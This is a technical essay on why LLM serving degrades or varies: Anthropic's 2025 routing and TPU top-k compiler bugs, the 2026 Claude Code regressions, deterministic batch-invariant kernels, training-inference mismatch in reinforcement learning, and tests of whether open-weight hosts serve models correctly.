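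From 5 August, Anthropic's router sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the long-text servers by mistake. The share began to rise on 29 August, after engineers made a routine change to load balancing, and reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The error was much rarer on the other platforms, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. Anthropic didn't explain why the long-text servers gave worse answers to short requests. Some methods for making a model handle longer texts rescale the way it encodes each token's position, which can reduce accuracy on short texts, but this is only a possible cause.

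About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted. The effect was uneven because the routing was "sticky", meaning that later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as the earlier ones. Suppose 100 people send ten messages each, and 16% of the messages go to the wrong server. If the router chose a server afresh for each message, about 83 people would be affected, most of them only once or twice. If everyone stayed on one server, 16 people would get ten bad replies each. The overall error rate is the same, but sticky routing concentrates the errors on a few users, who become certain that the model is broken while everyone else sees nothing wrong.

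The stray characters came from a configuration that Anthropic deployed to its TPU servers on 25 August. An optimisation meant to speed up text generation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some users who wrote in English found a Thai greeting or Chinese characters in the middle of a reply, and others got code with obvious syntax errors. The fault did not affect Bedrock or Vertex AI.

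Anthropic noticed part of this quickly. *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (Willison, 2025) quotes a notice in which the company blamed a rollout of its inference software for 56.5 hours of worse answers from Opus 4.1, ending early on 28 August. This was probably the fault that produced the stray characters, since the dates match. It continued to affect Sonnet 4 for another five days.

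### How a model picks its next token

The lost tokens are harder to explain, because the fault was in the last step of generation. For each position in a reply, the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. The serving software turns the scores into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z(v) / T) / Σᵤ exp(z(u) / T)

The temperature T controls how random the choice is. As T approaches zero, nearly all the probability goes to the highest-scoring token, and the software takes that token. At higher temperatures, it draws a token at random according to the probabilities.

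A vocabulary contains many thousands of tokens. Even if each unsuitable token is very unlikely, their combined probability is large enough to spoil a long text occasionally. Anthropic therefore uses top-p sampling. The software sorts the tokens from most to least likely, keeps the shortest list whose probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and draws only from that list.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and the threshold is 0.99 (the probabilities are made up):

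| Next token | Probability | Chance after top-p | Chance if the top token is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.900 | 90.5% | 0 |
| located | 0.050 | 5.0% | 52.6% |
| a | 0.030 | 3.0% | 31.6% |
| Sydney | 0.015 | 1.5% | 15.8% |
| All others | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |

If the software drops "Canberra", the model becomes ten times as likely to give the wrong answer "Sydney". Usually, though, the model writes "located" or "a" and can still finish the sentence correctly. A fault like this can therefore occur often but do visible harm only sometimes.

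Sorting the whole vocabulary for every token is slow, particularly because Claude's models are split across dozens of chips and each chip holds only some of the probabilities. Top-k selection reduces the work by fetching only the k most likely tokens.

### Two precisions in one calculation

In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU software occasionally dropped the most likely token when the temperature was zero. The model computed probabilities in the 16-bit format bfloat16, but the part of the TPU that processes lists of numbers works natively in 32 bits. XLA, the compiler that translates the program for the TPU, can save time by leaving some operations in 32 bits. The setting that permits this, xla_allow_excess_precision, is on by default.

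XLA converted only some of the operations to 32-bit precision, so steps that should have agreed on the most likely token disagreed. In simplified form, one step finds the highest probability and another keeps the tokens that reach it. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.0039 apart. If the top token has a probability of 0.9010, a step that works in bfloat16 rounds the maximum to 0.9023. A step that works in 32 bits then compares 0.9010 with 0.9023 and discards the token.

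In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers added a workaround for the temperature-zero case. In August 2025 they reproduced the mismatch in a very small program and traced it to the XLA setting, which was working as designed. They then rewrote the sampling code to remove the mixed precision and handle tokens near the top-p threshold more carefully. Believing they had fixed the cause, they removed the workaround.

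### The compiler bug behind the workaround

The workaround had also been hiding a fault in approximate top-k, a faster version of top-k selection. *Faster Approx. Top-K* (2025) describes the usual method, which dates from 2022. The software divides the list into groups, keeps the largest value in each group, and sorts only those winners. It can miss a token that shares a group with a more likely one. If tokens fall at random into L groups, the chance of losing the token ranked r is

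1 − (1 − 1/L)^(r − 1)

With 1,000 groups, the approximation loses the 40th-ranked token 3.8% of the time and the second-ranked token 0.1% of the time. It never loses the top token, because that token ranks first in whichever group it is in. Anthropic had accepted the approximation because its errors should affect only unlikely tokens.

The code that XLA produced for the TPU broke this guarantee. For some batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results, even though the same program ran correctly on an ordinary processor. The December workaround was designed for a missing top token and could work regardless of the cause, which is presumably why nobody had seen the compiler bug before. After the workaround was removed, Haiku 3.5 began to lose its most likely tokens, whatever the temperature setting.

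The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The result also changed with the operations that ran before or after the selection, and with whether an engineer had switched on debugging tools. The way XLA compiles programs helps explain these inconsistencies. It compiles a program for arrays of a fixed size, so a batch of eight requests and a batch of sixteen can run different machine code, and the batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. XLA also merges neighbouring operations, so a change nearby, or a debugging tool that reads out an intermediate result, can make it compile the selection differently. Batch size can slightly alter the output of a healthy system too, which makes a real fault of this kind harder to recognise.

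Anthropic rolled back the new code for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September. Its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two bugs as resolved on 9 September and added Opus 3 to the affected models on 12 September, after engineers noticed that complaints about that model fitted the same bug. They could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled the code back there too. They found that exact top-k was no longer as slow as it once was, so they switched to it and moved some other operations to 32-bit precision. Anthropic warned that exact top-k may include slightly different tokens near the top-p threshold, and that a few users might want to adjust their settings.

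### Why the tests and the gradual release missed them

Before a release, Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, and engineers tried the model by hand. None of the evaluations showed the decline that users were reporting. Anthropic said this was partly because Claude can recover from isolated mistakes, and admitted that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations.

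Some arithmetic shows how hard the routing error was to see in an average. Suppose Sonnet 4 normally gets 80% of test questions right and only 60% on the wrong servers (made-up figures). With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall score falls by 0.16 points. The standard error of a score on n questions is

√(0.8 · 0.2 / n)

A test needs 250,000 questions for a drop of 0.16 points to equal two standard errors. In the worst hour, when 16% of requests were misrouted, the score would fall by 3.2 points, and 625 questions would be enough. But the questions would have to pass through the same router as users' messages. A test sent directly to a correctly configured server gives the normal score no matter how many questions it contains.

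Anthropic also releases changes to a small "canary" group first. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes the purpose as exposing some production traffic to a new version so that defects show up while doing little harm. This works only if the operator can tell a bad canary from a good one, and Anthropic's measurements were too noisy for that. A canary group may also have missed the compiler bug if its servers didn't run the batch sizes that triggered it. The increase in misrouting on 29 August came from a load balancing change, which engineers had no particular reason to treat as a risk to answer quality.

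The remaining evidence was users' complaints, which in early August looked like normal variation. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, noted at the time that complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded. By the end of the month, three faults overlapped, with different symptoms on different models and platforms. Anthropic had no good way to connect complaints with recent changes, so when complaints surged on 29 August, nobody immediately thought of the load balancer. Its privacy rules also restricted when engineers could read conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. The rules protected users, but engineers often lacked the examples they needed to reproduce a bug.

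Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and said it would run them continuously on its production systems. It also promised tools for investigating complaints without giving engineers wider access to conversations.

### What avionics controls would have done

Configuration management is the control that best fits the routing error. DO-178C requires a developer to identify every version of the software and its settings, control changes to them, and make sure the approved version is the one loaded on the aircraft. A flight computer normally runs one approved configuration, so this mostly means checking part numbers. Anthropic had at least two configurations of Sonnet 4 in service, both presumably intended, and the mistake was sending some requests to the wrong one. An inventory of servers would have shown nothing wrong. Configuration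 management would have caught the error only if it also covered requests, for example if every long-text server logged each short request it received. There should have been no such requests, so even 0.8% would have stood out on 5 August, without any measurement of answer quality.

Strict configuration management would also have helped after Anthropic found a fault. An avionics developer who finds a defect in a component has to work out which other products contain it. Anthropic rolled back the faulty sampling code on Haiku 3.5 eight days before it did so on Opus 3, apparently because it waited for evidence of harm on each model.

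The relevant control for the stray characters is testing on the target hardware. Under DO-178C, some tests should run on the flight computer or something very close to it, because certain errors appear only there. Tests on TPUs with the production settings would probably have caught this fault, provided they generated enough text. If one reply in 10,000 contained a stray character, a team would need about 30,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, by the 3/n rule. A company of this size could easily check that many, because a short script can look for Thai letters in an answer to an English question. Anthropic added such tests to its deployment process afterwards, but they would miss a fault that favoured the wrong English word. Comparing the token probabilities with those of a trusted implementation would detect both kinds of fault.

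Aviation usually relies on testing the compiled program rather than qualifying the compiler, and I think that would have been the better choice for this compiler bug. Qualifying XLA would mean testing it against its requirements, and a test of top-k selection on its own could easily have passed because the fault depended on the batch size and the neighbouring operations. Qualification would have been more useful against the mixed precision of 2024. XLA was working as its designers intended, but a user who had to write down its settings and known limitations might have noticed that one of them allowed 32-bit results in a 16-bit calculation.

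Testing the compiled sampler would have had a good chance of exposing the bug if the tests covered every batch size and model in service. The tests would need to check a simple requirement, that the selected tokens include the most likely one. A server could also check this while it generates text, because finding a single maximum takes much less work than sorting. A team that adds a workaround for a lost token would normally keep a test for lost tokens with it. If that test had remained after the workaround was removed, and had run at the affected batch sizes, it would have failed before the release.

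Searching a compiler directly for miscompilation bugs is also becoming more practical. *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit* (Lebar, 2026) describes using AI models to do this. In early trials, a newer model cut the cost of finding each serious bug to perhaps a fifth.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

All these controls apply to the system that turns a prompt into tokens. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code again complained of worse answers, but this time that system was working properly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the model.

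On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long Claude thinks before it acts, from high to medium. Opus 4.6 had sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort performed slightly worse but made waits much shorter. Users could switch back, but most kept the default, and many found the product less intelligent. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

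On 26 March Anthropic tried to reduce the processing needed to resume old conversations. Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning with each new message, so that Claude has a record of why it acted as it did. The server deletes its cached copy of a conversation after a period of inactivity, so if a user returned after more than an hour, it would have to process everything again. Claude Code was supposed to drop the old reasoning once at that point, but because of a bug, it kept dropping all but the latest block of reasoning at every later turn. Without the record of why it had made its changes, Claude repeated itself and chose odd tools. Each deletion also made the cached copy unusable, which probably explains why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

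The bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in conversations that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. Opus 4.7 later found it when the company gave the model the faulty code and the related repositories to review, but Opus 4.6 did not.

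The last change was a line added on 16 April to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. It instructed Claude to write at most 25 words between tool uses and at most 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of tests had shown no harm. Engineers later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 with the line in place, and the engineers withdrew it on 20 April.

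A replica of the trained model that was bit-identical on every chip would have behaved just as badly in all three cases. Assurance therefore has to cover more than the weights and kernels. The ED-324 draft already includes the data processing that a model needs to run in its machine learning constituent. For Claude Code, that would have to include the system prompt, the code that assembles the conversation and the default settings, as well as the router and token selection that failed in 2025. The cache bug resembles the bird detector's missing division by ten because a correct model received the wrong input in both cases.

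Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and it wants more of its staff to use exactly the version that customers have. The effort setting is the hardest of the three to fit into such a scheme because nothing malfunctioned. Change control would have recorded the new default and required a retest, but Anthropic had tested it and judged the loss of quality acceptable. It misjudged the requirement, which was how much quality users would give up for speed.

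## Why the same prompt gives different outputs, and kernels that prevent it

The compiler bug at Anthropic made results vary with batch size, but they also vary with batch size on a server that is working normally. The same prompt often produces different text even at temperature zero, when the software always takes the most likely token and the text should be the same every time.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The 1,000 replies, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the place of Feynman's birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens,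 New York" and eight with "New York City".

### How other people's requests change the arithmetic

The kernels that compute a language model's output normally give the same result regardless of the order in which a GPU's threads finish. Some other kernels add up the threads' results as they arrive, in an unpredictable order, and this is the usual explanation for why the same prompt gives different outputs. Horace He multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same bits every time. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) also reports identical bits from separate cards of the same GPU model.

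The batch size varies with how busy the server is. With a large batch, a kernel can give each of the GPU's cores a whole row of numbers to add up. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the kernel splits each row between several cores and then combines their subtotals. This changes the order of the additions, which changes the rounding.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant decimal digits. The score of the token "New" is the sum of 1.00 and seven terms of 0.004, and the score of "Queens" is always 1.01 (made-up figures):

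| Server | How the kernel adds the eight numbers | Score of "New" | Chosen token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | One core adds from left to right, and each 0.004 disappears in rounding | 1.00 | Queens |
| Quiet | Two cores get 1.00 and 0.016, and the kernel adds these subtotals | 1.02 | New |

Real kernels keep more digits, so the differences are much smaller and can change the output only when two tokens are nearly tied. In another of He's tests, a row multiplied on its own differed from the same row in a batch of 2,048 by less than one part in a million, relative to the size of the numbers in the sum. But a reply of 1,000 tokens has 1,000 chances for a near-tie.

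Batch size matters less when the model reads a long prompt. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* found no effect for prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens, apparently because their matrix multiplications are large enough to occupy the GPU at any batch size. Batch size still had an effect when the model generated its reply one token at a time.

### Fixing the order of the additions

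A kernel is batch-invariant if the result for one request doesn't depend on the size of the batch or on the request's place in it. Most operations in a language model already have this property because they act on one number at a time. The three that add up long lists of numbers need to be changed to have it.

The simplest is RMSNorm, which rescales a row of numbers x by its typical size and multiplies it by learned weights w:

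y = w · x / √(mean(x²))

The mean requires a sum over the whole row. To keep the order of addition the same, the kernel always assigns each row to a single core, even if a small batch leaves other cores idle. Small batches finish quickly, so the slowdown is usually tolerable.

For matrix multiplication, a kernel divides the output into tiles and gives each tile to one core. An output of 1,024 × 1,024 numbers contains only 64 tiles of 128 × 128, too few to keep a large GPU busy, so ordinary libraries also split the sums within each tile. For small batches, they may also switch to different chip instructions, which can add numbers in a different order. To keep the order fixed, Horace He compiled one configuration and used it for every batch size, which was about 20% slower than Nvidia's library.

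Attention is harder. To generate a token, the model combines the cached keys and values of all earlier tokens, which takes too long on one core when the text is long. The kernel therefore has to split the keys and values into pieces, and ordinary kernels choose the number of pieces according to the load. With 1,000 earlier tokens, four pieces would have 250 tokens each and two would have 500. He fixed the size of the pieces instead, for example at 256, so that 1,000 tokens always make three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

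The split between cached and new tokens can also change the order. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens and handles 80 cached tokens separately from 48 new ones. It needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones, but would need only four if it processed all 128 together. He's version writes the new keys and values into the cache first, so the kernel always processes one continuous list.

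With all three changes, the 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical.

### What serving engines offer, and the cost

The first version of He's batch-invariant kernels was slow. On one GPU, Qwen3-8B took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short replies with the ordinary kernels of vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, and 55 seconds with the batch-invariant ones. Improving the attention kernel cut that to 42 seconds. Within two weeks, the developers of SGLang, another open-source serving program, had built a deterministic mode on this work. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that this mode took 24% to 55% longer than the normal mode. In one test with a shared opening text, 50 trials gave up to 18 different outputs in normal mode and one in deterministic mode.

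SGLang's deterministic mode also works above temperature zero. The user supplies a seed, and the software uses it to compute random noise for each candidate token, adds the noise to the token's score, and picks the token with the highest total. The same prompt and seed give the same reply, and replies still vary across seeds, as intended.

In late November 2026, vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* still described the feature as a beta. It listed support for Nvidia, AMD and Intel chips, and several dozen tested models, including gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1. An earlier version listed support only for Nvidia's H and B series. On Huawei's Ascend line, vLLM needs a separate library of operators and supports only some of the chips.

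Batch-invariant kernels can still be much slower. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured vLLM 0.25.0 and found that one step of generation for 32 requests took 88.4 milliseconds in batch-invariant mode instead of 19.4. Across three large models, throughput fell by up to 74%. CoRun instead keeps the fast kernels and controls the batch. Most fast kernels give a request the same result anywhere in a batch of fixed size, so CoRun processes each prompt alone and then pads every generation batch to 256 places. With this method, the same step took 32.6 milliseconds. The method suits large offline jobs, but on a quiet server it wastes computation on up to 255 padded places for one real request. Zhao and colleagues tested repeatability on only 32 prompts per model and up to eight tokens per reply, so for longer replies they rely mostly on a proof from the properties of the kernels.

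*LLM-42* (2026) reports that on a server handling a mixture of requests, a single request for deterministic output pushed its whole batch onto the slow kernels and cut throughput by 56%. The paper's method instead generates text with the fast kernels, periodically checks it with a fixed-order calculation, and goes back if a token differs. The check adds work only for requests that need repeatability.

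DeepSeek took the most direct approach and wrote batch-invariant kernels for its entire V4 model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes their overhead as minimal. If so, much of the overhead elsewhere comes from kernels that nobody has optimised as thoroughly as the standard ones. That optimisation is easier for a company that serves one model on one type of chip than for the developers of a general program like vLLM.

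### Other chips and other numbers of GPUs

Batch invariance removes only one source of variation. CoRun's guarantee, for example, applies only when the chip type, kernel versions, number format and number of GPUs stay the same. Different GPU generations have different instructions for matrix multiplication, and none of these systems guarantees bit-identical outputs across generations.

The guarantee can fail even on supported hardware. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`* (monishver11) describes a vLLM test that compares ordinary generation with a faster method, in which a small model proposes tokens and the large one checks four positions at once. With batch invariance switched on, the two outputs should always match. They did on other hardware, but the test failed intermittently on Nvidia's L4 GPUs.

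The number of GPUs matters because large models rarely fit on one. In tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of a weight matrix. For some layers, each GPU computes a partial sum and the GPUs then add these together, so using eight GPUs instead of four changes how the additions are grouped. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, ran Qwen3-8B in 12 combinations of batch size and GPU count and got 12 different replies to every question in a mathematics competition. Batch-invariant kernels reduced this to an average of 7.87 different replies per question.

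Their remedy is to add numbers in a fixed tree. For eight partial products, the order is always

((p₁ + p₂) + (p₃ + p₄)) + ((p₅ + p₆) + (p₇ + p₈))

One GPU can compute the whole expression, two can take the left and right halves, or four can take a pair each, and each addition combines the same two numbers however many GPUs share the work. With this method, all 12 combinations gave the same reply, but generation was 22% to 63% slower than with ordinary kernels. That slowdown includes the time added by batch invariance. vLLM now fixes the order in which GPUs combine their results, but its documented guarantee covers only changes in batch size and request order.

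### When the generator and the trainer disagree

In reinforcement learning, small numerical differences can affect training as well as the model's replies. Developers usually generate a model's practice answers with a fast program such as vLLM and compute the weight updates with a separate training program. Both programs load the same weights, but they use different kernels and assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B in which the generator produced "The problem states that", but the trainer's most likely token after "states" was a colon followed by a line break.

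The update assumes that the tokens were sampled from the trainer's probabilities, p. For each token, the trainer calculates how changing the weights would alter log p and multiplies this gradient by the reward. If the tokens were sampled from the generator's probabilities, q, the average of these products is wrong unless the trainer also multiplies each one by p/q.

A choice between two tokens shows why. Suppose one adjustable weight makes token A more likely and B less likely, and both tokens earn a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn (the figures are made up):

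| | Token A | Token B | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer's probability p | 0.50 | 0.50 | |
| Generator's probability q | 0.52 | 0.48 | |
| Gradient of log p | 0.5 | −0.5 | |
| Contribution with tokens from p | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Contribution with tokens from q | 0.26 | −0.24 | 0.02 |
| The same, multiplied by p/q | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |

Without the ratio, the update makes A more likely only because the generator favours it. The generator then loads the new weights, and if its arithmetic still favours A by 0.02, the next update pushes in the same direction. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) calls this drift and identifies it as the main cause of instability. Subtracting the average reward for each prompt, as most training methods do, reduces drift but doesn't remove it. A half-written answer that already contains a mistake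 still has a below-average expected reward, so the trainer moves away from the generator there.

The ratio is exact on average but can be very noisy. If the trainer gives a token a probability of 0.05 and the generator gives it 0.001, that token gets a weight of 50. To correct for a whole reply, the trainer has to multiply the ratios of all its tokens, and 1,000 ratios of 1.01 multiply to about 21,000. In mixture-of-experts models, a tiny difference can also send a token to a different expert and change the probabilities sharply. For one such model, *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports an error bound for the exact correction that is more than 20 times the bound on random error without correction. Most training software therefore caps large ratios or discards the tokens that have them, which brings back some of the bias.

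### Three ways to repair the update

Published experiments try to correct the update, reduce the difference between the programs, or eliminate it. He's post compares the first and third approaches with using neither. With neither, the reward collapsed partway through training. Training ran smoothly when the update was corrected with the ratio, and also without the ratio when the two programs produced identical bits.

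Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, reduced the difference by switching both programs from BF16 to FP16, which rounds more finely. This made the mismatch over whole replies about 24 times smaller. They tested it on 1,460 mathematics problems that a small model could already solve between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound method should have reached nearly 100%. In BF16, a standard method called GRPO peaked at 73% or 84%, depending on the training software, and then collapsed. Capping the ratio of each token only delayed the collapse. Discarding whole replies with large ratios kept training stable but slow and reached 95%, compared with 99% for FP16.

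FP16 did not make the original model noticeably better at mathematics, so the gain came from training. The format can only represent values up to about 65,500, and Qi and colleagues acknowledge that very large models may exceed this limit. They also point out that a corrected update still improves the model as the trainer computes it, but users get the model as the generator computes it. Matching the two programs more closely also reduces this gap.

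*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* provides the cleanest evidence that rounding alone can ruin a training run. Its VeXact generator uses the trainer's model code and fixed-order kernels, so the generator and trainer compute identical probabilities. In a run with a 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model, the reward under vLLM fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280. With VeXact, it kept rising and reached 0.753. In a smaller experiment on primary-school mathematics, the model solved 73% of the problems at the first attempt with Zhang and colleagues' tree kernels, compared with 60% with ordinary BF16.

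But a mismatch doesn't always cause a collapse. Marek and Ryabinin trained the base version of the same 30-billion-weight model for 800 steps with a mildly quantized generator and no correction. The data and training settings differed, and these probably matter as much as the rounding. *Beyond Precision* (2026) found that ratio corrections sometimes only postponed the collapse, so it treats the problem as one of optimisation and adjusts the learning rate.

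Marek and Ryabinin's own correction, score centering, subtracts the average gradient that the generator's probabilities would produce. In the table above that average is 0.02, so the false update disappears without any large ratio. It worked at least as well as ratio methods when the generator was quantized. It does less well when the generator's weights are out of date, which happens whenever the two programs run in parallel and the generator is still finishing old replies. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two causes in 40-step runs on a number puzzle with a 0.6-billion-weight model:

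| Correction | Accuracy with an FP8 generator | Accuracy with a generator that kept its initial weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Ratio, capped at 2 | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

The model started at 8.2% and reached 46.5% when the generator used current weights in BF16. According to Li, Zhou and Lan, subtracting rounding error works because it stays roughly constant. The error from old weights grows with every update, and each uncorrected remainder makes the next one larger. Eventually the only good remedy is to send the generator current weights.

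This limits what identical kernels can achieve, because they remove only the rounding error. They also prevent the generator from running in FP8 for speed while the trainer uses BF16. *s$^3$* (November 2026), a report on training groups of cooperating agents, describes that combination, with weights up to four updates old. Its training method discards tokens with extreme ratios and applies score centering. I think this approach is usually better for a large training run, since the team needs a correction for old weights anyway. Bit-identical programs are more useful as a reference for checking whether a failing run has a numerical problem or some other fault.

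### What a repeatable implementation can show

Repeatability lets a back-to-back test require identical outputs. The helicopter team had to allow a tolerance for rounding, which could mask a small converter bug. If a server always gives the same bits for the same request, a team that moves it to a new data centre with the same chips and software can treat any changed bit as a fault. After a kernel update, the team needs a tolerance again, because a correct new kernel may round differently.

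Fault diagnosis improves more. On a batch-invariant server, Anthropic's engineers could have run one prompt in batches of several sizes and known that any difference in the output was an error. They could also have used the prompt, the seed and the server's settings to reproduce a bad reply that a user had received. Repeatability would also meet the Stuttgart researchers' precondition for qualifying a tool, at least for one fixed combination of chip and software.

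Repeatable output can still be wrong. The bird detector without its division by ten gives the same wrong label every time. A fixed order of addition isn't necessarily more accurate either. In the example with "New" and "Queens", the exact sum is 1.028, so the model should choose "New". A batch-invariant kernel that always added from left to right would make it choose "Queens" on every request, and a tester would no longer see the variation that might have revealed the problem. Testers of a repeatable system therefore need to check the probabilities as well as the text to find answers that depend on a near-tie.

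Making two programs identical can also hide bugs. Marek and Ryabinin list undetected bugs in either program among the causes of mismatch in reinforcement learning, so a mismatch can help reveal a bug. A bug in the kernels that VeXact shares with its trainer would affect both programs and leave the measured difference at zero. A library shared by two training frameworks presents the same problem. A team that adopts shared kernels should keep an independent implementation to compare them with.

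## The same open weights served by different companies

Any company can download an open-weight model and sell access to it, so there are many independent implementations to compare. Customers tend to choose a host by price and speed, assuming that the same weights give the same answers everywhere. If two hosts' answers differ by more than chance, at least one of them has altered the weights, configured the software differently or made a mistake in it.

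A host can run the published weights and still give bad answers. Some tests show whether a host runs those weights, some show whether its software computes the model's output correctly, and some show only whether its results are good enough.

### Moonshot AI's test of tool calls

Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) says the company built a test because its open model Kimi K2 performed inconsistently from one host to another and customers had no easy way to check. The test covers tool calls, in which the model doesn't write a reply but a structured request, such as the name of a search function and the words to search for, and another program runs it. The request has to fit a schema, which lists the fields the tool accepts. One wrong name can make the call useless, so tool calls expose small errors that a reader of ordinary text might never notice.

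The verifier sends 4,000 requests to a host and to Moonshot AI's own service. It counts how many replies end in a tool call, how many end in ordinary text and how many calls break the schema. It computes a similarity score from the distance between the two sets of counts. SourcePulse's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a summary of the project, lists scores for the September 2025 version of K2. Moonshot AI's faster service reached 99.26%, NovitaAI 92.87%, Groq 89.39%, Nebius 70.49% and AtlasCloud 48.93%.

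A score based on totals has a weakness. A host that made the right number of tool calls, but in response to the wrong requests, would look perfect. The current verifier therefore also compares individual requests, using the F1 score:

F1 = 2 · P · R / (P + R)

P is the share of the host's tool calls that came on requests where the official service also called a tool. R is the share of the official service's tool calls that the host matched. Even a flawless host would probably score below 100%, because the model picks its tokens partly at random.

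vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes what an engineer found on running this test with the open-source serving program:

| | Moonshot AI's service | vLLM at first | vLLM after the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that ended in a tool call | 1,286 | 248 | 1,325 |
| Calls that broke the schema | 0 | 30 | 318 |
| Successful calls | 1,286 | 218 | 1,007 |

Most of the failures came from the chat template, and none came from rounding. The template is a small program published with the model that turns a conversation into the single text the model reads. It can add a marker at the end to show that the assistant's turn has begun. As a security measure, vLLM passes a template only the options that the template explicitly declares, and Kimi's template had not declared the option that adds this marker. Without the marker, the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of answering.

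Another fault affected conversations that contained an earlier tool call with no accompanying text. vLLM converted the empty text into a list with one empty item, and the template printed the list, including its brackets, into the prompt. The parser, the code that reads the model's tool calls, also had a fault. It required names like "functions.search:2", so it discarded a usable call when the model wrote "search:2". Moonshot AI's service avoids this by renaming old tool calls in the conversation before passing it to the model.

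After the fixes, F1 was 83.57%, but almost a quarter of the calls still broke the schema. In some of them, the model called a tool that the current request didn't offer. Moonshot AI's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which blocks any token that would name an unavailable tool. vLLM had no such component at the time. Because the official service adds the Enforcer to the published weights, a host that ran those weights perfectly could still score badly against it. Moonshot AI also competes with the hosts it tests, which is a reason to want independent measurements as well.

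The company later replaced the test with a broader one, released with its Kimi K2.6 model. According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many of the strange scores that users had reported came from wrong sampling settings. Moonshot AI's own service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p threshold of 0.95 when the model reasons before answering. The new test first checks that a host enforces such settings, then covers image input, tool calls, programming and competition mathematics. The mathematics section is meant to expose cache bugs and quantization losses in long answers. The full test takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot AI also gives hosts early access to new models and works with the developers of vLLM and SGLang on fixes, so that one fix reaches many hosts.

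### gpt-oss in August 2025

OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, and the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis soon compared hosts of the larger one, gpt-oss-120b. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reports the median score of 32 runs on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition:

| Host | First results | 20 August |
|---|---|---|
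| Cerebras, Fireworks, Together AI and three others | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | not listed |
| Google Vertex | not listed | 83.3% |

The competition has 30 questions, so Azure's typical run got 24 right, compared with 28 for the best hosts. Lucas Pickup of Microsoft explained that Azure had been running an old version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning effort setting, so customers who asked for high effort got medium. CompactifAI scored low because it sells compressed versions of open models. It advertises that they keep the original accuracy, but this result does not support that claim.

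Willison believed that most of the hosts that scored 93.3% were using the latest vLLM. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since a bug in vLLM would lower all their scores. OpenAI has since added a compatibility test to the model's code repository so that hosts can check their tool calling and templates.

Differences of this kind also occur outside large hosts. When Durner tested the security of the smaller gpt-oss-20b, results sometimes differed by 10 points or more between a desktop GPU running Hugging Face's software and a data-centre GPU running vLLM.

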